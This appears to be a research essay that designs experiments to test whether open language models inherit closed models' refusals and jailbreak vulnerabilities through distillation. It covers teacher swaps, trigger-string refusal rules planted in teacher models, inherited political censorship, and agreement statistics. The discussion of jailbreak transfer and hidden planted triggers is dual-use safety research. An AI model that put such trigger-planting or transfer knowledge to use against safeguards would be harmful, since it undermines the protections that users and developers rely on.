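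Random variation could easily hide an effect of this size. Meade and colleagues found a standard deviation of about 20 points between suffixes on a single model. If the four rates varied that much independently, the standard error of $D$ would be $20/\sqrt{n}$ with $n$ suffixes per student. An effect of 11.5 points would then be two standard errors from zero with about 12 suffixes per student, and allowing for differences between training runs would require more.

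In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) ran part of this design with open teachers. They trained one copy of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B to accept harm to people in pursuit of a goal and another to avoid it. Both copies and the original answered the same science and reasoning questions. They kept only questions that every version could answer correctly, so the training data contained no harmful requests or refusals. They trained three smaller models on each set of answers and tested how often these students gave up an operational goal to avoid a stated risk of harm.

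| Student | Before training | Harm-accepting teacher | Original teacher | Harm-avoiding teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.3% | 31.0% | 45.6% | 58.7% |
| Ministral-8B | 14.0% | 18.9% | 25.1% | 34.2% |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 24.1% | 28.1% | 44.7% | 51.5% |

*Share of scenarios in which the student avoided harm, from Tang and Yen.*

The students followed their teachers even though they had different base models. When Tang and Yen repeated the training for Qwen and Granite, the gap between the harm-avoiding and harm-accepting conditions ranged from 16.7 to 27.7 points. But the effect depended on the teacher. When the teachers were versions of a Mistral model, Granite's gap almost disappeared.

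On two tests of harmful requests, the students' refusals didn't differ by teacher in any consistent order. This is weak evidence about whether refusals transfer, because the three teachers refused at similar rates. Testing this by swapping teachers would require teachers that refuse different requests.

The results for the original teacher are more informative. Training on its answers raised the share of SORRY-Bench requests that Qwen2.5-7B fulfilled from 34% to 49%, but lowered Ministral's from 68% to 58% and Granite's from 33% to 25%. The gap between the highest and lowest of the three students was 35 points before training and 33 after, so sharing a teacher barely brought their refusal rates closer together, at least when the teacher's answers contained no refusals.

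### Removing or replacing the refusals

A simple way to test whether a student model copies its teacher's refusals is to delete them from the teacher's answers before training. If people replace the refusals instead but only reword them, they remove the closed model's phrases but keep its choice of which requests to refuse. To remove that choice as well, they have to answer the prompts without seeing the model's responses.

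Even after all of this, the models might share jailbreaks for a reason unrelated to convergence. Angell and colleagues increased jailbreak transfer by training a student only on the teacher's harmless answers, so the experiment also needs a student trained on none of the closed model's text.

The form of the replacements could also spoil the comparison. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, fine-tuned base models on the same harmful requests but varied the structure of the refusals. Some had a stock refusal followed by a reason, while others had only the stock refusal or only the reason. They tested the models on XSTest-Safe, a set of harmless prompts that look harmful, such as questions about "killing" a computer process.

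| Refusals in the training data | Harmless look-alikes that Llama 3.1 8B answered |
|---|---|
| Stock sentence, then reason | 39% |
| Reason, then stock sentence | 60% |
| Stock sentence only | 48% |
| Reason only | 71% |

*From Kim and Kim. All four versions answered between 2% and 6% of harmful requests.*

Moving one sentence from the beginning to the end raised the rate by 21 points. If a closed model opens with "I can't help with that" and the human writers start with their reasons, the two students will refuse different requests even if their teachers refused the same ones. The writers therefore have to match the length and structure of the closed model's refusals.

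Using another model to paraphrase the answers would be cheaper than hiring people, but the paraphrases could keep the teacher's influence and add the paraphrasing model's own. Tang and Yen had each of their three student models rewrite the teachers' answers, and the gap between harm-avoiding and harm-accepting teachers persisted in every combination of rewriter and student. When Ministral rewrote the original teacher's answers, Qwen2.5-7B's harm avoidance ended up 14.5 points below its untrained level, but when Granite rewrote them, it ended up 18.6 points above.

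Some of the teacher's influence seems to come from a few ordinary words that no filter for refusals would catch. At about 2% of positions, the harm-accepting and harm-avoiding teachers would have chosen different next tokens. Leaving those positions out of the training loss reduced the gap by 28% for Qwen and 64% for Granite, compared with leaving out the same number of random positions.

### A model from before ChatGPT

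Researchers could pretrain a model only on text from before November 2022, so that the text contains no ChatGPT refusals, and have people write all of its fine-tuning data, including the refusals. If the model still agrees with closed models on borderline requests, and jailbreaks still transfer between them, copying ChatGPT can't be the reason.

The pretraining text of LLaMA 1, Llama 2 and Pythia predates ChatGPT, but fine-tuning data free of ChatGPT's influence is harder to find. Even Guanaco, which was fine-tuned on volunteers' conversations, sometimes sounded like ChatGPT. People who have used chatbots know how they refuse and may imitate them without meaning to, so answers that people wrote before ChatGPT came out would be safer to train on.

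A much earlier cut-off is also possible. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a model pretrained on historical text. According to the paper, ordinary fine-tuning would reintroduce modern language, even if obvious modern facts were filtered out or a modern model imitated the old style. The instruction data therefore uses only words from a pre-1913 source passage, plus a short list of function words.

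Teaching such a model to refuse under the same rule would require period text in which people turn down requests. The model would be about as free of chatbot influence as a language model can be, but its training text would contain nothing about malware or most modern drugs, so researchers could compare it with Claude only on older kinds of wrongdoing, such as poisoning, forgery and blackmail. If it didn't resemble Claude, the result would also be hard to interpret, because a small model with an unusual vocabulary may differ for many reasons.

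A paired experiment would avoid most of that problem. Researchers could pretrain two otherwise identical models on the same old web text, adding a known number of ChatGPT refusals to the text for one of them. Training more copies with larger numbers of refusals would show how many it takes to change a model's own refusals, which no comparison of existing models can show.

### Planting an arbitrary rule

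Researchers can train a teacher model to refuse every request containing a particular meaningless string, train student models on its answers, and check whether the students refuse those requests too. Two models might both refuse to explain how to make a bomb because both represent the harm, but they are very unlikely to share an arbitrary rule like this one unless one learned it from the other or both learned it from a common source.

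In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, students trained on the teachers' text refused 1.7% of prompts containing the trigger, no more than before training. One student trained on the teacher's probabilities refused 85.5%.

A search for the teacher's exact refusal sentence found no matches in the replies of that student or any other. Some students were refusing, but only a judge model detected it. A study that checks only for copied phrases could therefore miss a rule that a student learned from the teacher. Most of these results come from a single training run.

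Even when a student follows the rule, it may not have learned it from the teacher. In *Inherited or Learned?*, Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026) planted a rule in Qwen, Llama and Gemma teachers that made them refuse whenever a certain two-letter string appeared. They trained smaller students on answers to 3,000 prompts, 150 of which contained the string. They trained control students without a teacher, using the same prompts, the same planted refusal for those 150, and answers written by people for the rest.

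To check that a model was responding to the planted string, they also tested six other two-letter strings. Selectivity is the refusal rate for the planted string minus the average rate for the other six.

| Family, with the string at the end of the prompt | Teacher | Student with teacher | Student without teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 0.294 | 0.910 | 0.886 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.866 | 0.805 | 0.771 |
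| Qwen2.5 | 0.005 | 0.513 | 0.013 |

*Average selectivity over three teachers per family, from Sumit and colleagues.*

For Llama's and Gemma's students, the 150 examples were nearly enough to learn the rule without a teacher. Only Qwen's student, the smallest of the three, needed its teacher. Without the control students, the researchers would have credited the teachers with a rule that the students could learn from the data.

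The Llama students refused only 6% of prompts containing one of the wrong strings, while their teachers refused 71%. A student that copies a teacher's refusals can therefore learn a more precise rule than the teacher's.

The Qwen result complicates every experiment that uses human-written answers as a control. Sumit and colleagues trained another set of Qwen students on the teacher's text without its probabilities. These students refused 62% of prompts containing the string, compared with about 10% for the no-teacher students, although the two groups differed only in who had written the 2,850 answers without the string. Sumit and colleagues suggest that text from a model of the same family is easier to learn, which may leave a small student more capacity for the planted examples. In a teacher swap, a student trained on human answers might similarly refuse less often because those answers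 are harder to learn, even if they contain just as many refusals.

Political censorship offers a real-world version of this experiment. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) searched for topics that models refuse to discuss. One of the models was Llama 3.3 70B after DeepSeek had trained it on R1's outputs. It refused requests about Taiwan, human rights and other subjects sensitive to the Chinese government, while the original Llama and Claude 3.5 Haiku answered them. The models responded much more similarly to requests about illegal activities.

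A general representation of harm wouldn't make a model refuse to discuss Taiwan, so R1's outputs are the most likely source. Rager and colleagues caution that their method can't identify where a refusal came from, and DeepSeek may have included these refusals on purpose. The case still shows that two models can respond alike to requests about crime while only one refuses political questions, so a study limited to crime would have missed the clearest sign of copying.

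### A regression over existing models

Researchers could also estimate the effect of exposure from models that already exist. For each open model $i$ and closed model $j$, they would fit

$$T_{ij} = s_i + v_j + \beta E_{ij} + \gamma Z_{ij} + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

As before, $s_i$ and $v_j$ account for how well jailbreaks from $i$ transfer in general and how vulnerable $j$ is. $E_{ij}$ is $i$'s exposure to $j$, $Z_{ij}$ is whatever else the pair shares, such as public safety datasets, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is the remaining error. The distillation explanation predicts a positive $\beta$. With two students, two targets, no $Z_{ij}$, and an exposure of 1 to the student's own teacher and 0 to the other, $\beta$ equals the $D$ of the teacher swap.

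The main obstacle is measuring $E_{ij}$, since few developers disclose it. Researchers can count a closed model's answers in public fine-tuning data, such as Tulu 3's, but Tulu 3 is built on Llama 3.1, whose pretraining text isn't public.

Counting teacher-written text can also miss exposure entirely. In one of Tang and Yen's experiments, the students wrote all their own training answers and the teacher only scored them, using the probability it gave to each piece of text, so the count would be zero. Yet Qwen2.5-7B avoided harm in 35.8% of scenarios with the harm-avoiding teacher, compared with 28.4% with the harm-accepting one.

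Which topics a model refuses can even depend on the version researchers download. Rager and colleagues tested R1 1776, which the company Perplexity made by training the censorship out of DeepSeek's 70B student. A copy compressed to 8-bit numbers refused ten groups of topics that the full-precision copy answered.

### Why adjusting for similarity hides distillation

Distillation can make two models' representations more similar, and that similarity may be what allows jailbreaks to transfer. Adding representation similarity to the regression would therefore remove part of the effect that the researchers want to measure, because the estimated effect of exposure would include only transfer that similarity can't explain.

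Suppose that exposure raises similarity by $a$, that each unit of similarity raises transfer by $b$, and that exposure also raises transfer by $c$ in other ways. Then

$$\text{total effect} = ab + c$$

but a regression that holds similarity fixed estimates only $c$. In the experiment by Angell and colleagues, training raised the similarity between Gemma and its Qwen student by 0.14. Suppose, with invented numbers for the rest, that $b$ is 60 percentage points and $c$ is 3.1. Distillation then adds $0.14 \times 60 + 3.1 = 11.5$ points of transfer, but the adjusted regression reports 3.1 and hides almost three quarters of the effect.

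The adjusted estimate can even be negative. Suppose two pairs of models are equally similar, but only one pair involves distillation. The other pair must be similar for another reason, perhaps because both models trained on the same web pages. If those pages also help jailbreaks transfer in ways that the similarity measure doesn't capture, that pair will have more transfer than its similarity predicts, and distillation will seem to reduce transfer.

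To measure the whole effect of distillation, researchers should not adjust for how similar the student and teacher are afterwards, because distillation may have caused that similarity. They can adjust for how similar the two models were before distillation. Outsiders can make that adjustment only when the teacher is open.

### Measuring agreement beyond chance

Transfer rates don't show whether two models refuse the same requests. Cohen's kappa does, by comparing the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement $p_e$ that two models would reach by chance at their own refusal rates:

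$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Here is an invented example with 100 borderline requests:

| | Open model refuses | Open model answers |
|---|---|---|
| Closed model refuses | 30 | 10 |
| Closed model answers | 20 | 40 |

The models agree on 70 requests, so $p_o$ is 0.7. The closed model refuses 40% and the open model 50%, so chance agreement is $0.4 \times 0.5 + 0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.5$, and kappa is $0.2/0.5 = 0.4$.

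The test set should contain only borderline requests. Adding 100 blatantly harmful requests that both models refuse would raise kappa to 0.63, even though the models agree no better on the borderline ones. People, or models outside the study, should choose the requests, because picking ones on which the tested models disagree would automatically lower kappa.

Kappa also depends on how often each model refuses. Suppose another open model refuses only 10 of the 100 requests, all of which the closed model refuses too. It also agrees with the closed model on 70 requests, but its kappa is only 0.29, the highest possible value at those two refusal rates. A low kappa may therefore mean that one model is more permissive, not that the two refuse unrelated sets of requests. Reporting the highest possible kappa alongside the actual one helps distinguish these cases.

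Similar policies can produce a high kappa without copying. In a teacher swap, researchers can replace the transfer rate with kappa in the formula for $D$. Agreement from rules that all the companies share then cancels out, leaving the extra agreement between each student and its own teacher.

### What only the owners of closed models could do

The owner of a closed model could run a teacher swap with the model's filters turned off and check whether distillation made the student's activations more like the teacher's. The owner could also align the two models' coordinates, as Bosco and Srinivasan did for open models, and test whether the student's refusal direction controls refusal in the closed model.

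A company could also test whether its closed model learned from a rival's. It could pretrain two small versions of the model, one with suspected chatbot text removed, and compare their refusals. Outsiders can't do this because they don't have the training data or the recipe.

Two companies might be able to compare their closed models without sharing weights. They could run the same harmless prompts, exchange lists of each prompt's nearest neighbours and calculate the similarity measure that Angell and colleagues used. The lists would reveal something about each model, but far less than its activations would.

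### Open models from closed developers as stand-ins

OpenAI and Google keep their main models closed but have also released open ones, so researchers could use GPT-OSS-20B and a Gemma model as teachers A and B. They could then measure what they can't with GPT or Gemini, including similarity before and after distillation, and nobody could change the teachers or add filters during the experiment.

Such an experiment would show whether student models inherit refusals from GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma. The result would apply to GPT and Gemini only if the open models refuse like the closed ones, and having the same developer doesn't guarantee that. The open models are smaller, and their developers may have trained these models to refuse more firmly because they can't add filters or monitoring once someone has downloaded the weights.

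If a developer trained its open model on its closed model's answers, their resemblance would be another case of distillation. Researchers then couldn't count the two models as separate examples of convergence.

Researchers can partly check whether an open model is a good stand-in for a closed one without access to the closed model's internals. They could use kappa to test whether Gemma agrees more with Gemini than with GPT on borderline requests. They could also test whether jailbreaks found on a student of GPT-OSS-20B work better on closed GPT models than jailbreaks found on a student of Gemma do, and whether the reverse holds for Gemini. If the open models pass both checks, they would be reasonable substitutes for studying refusal boundaries and jailbreak transfer. The checks wouldn't show that GPT or Gemini refuses by the same internal mechanism as its open counterpart, which only OpenAI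 and Google can check.
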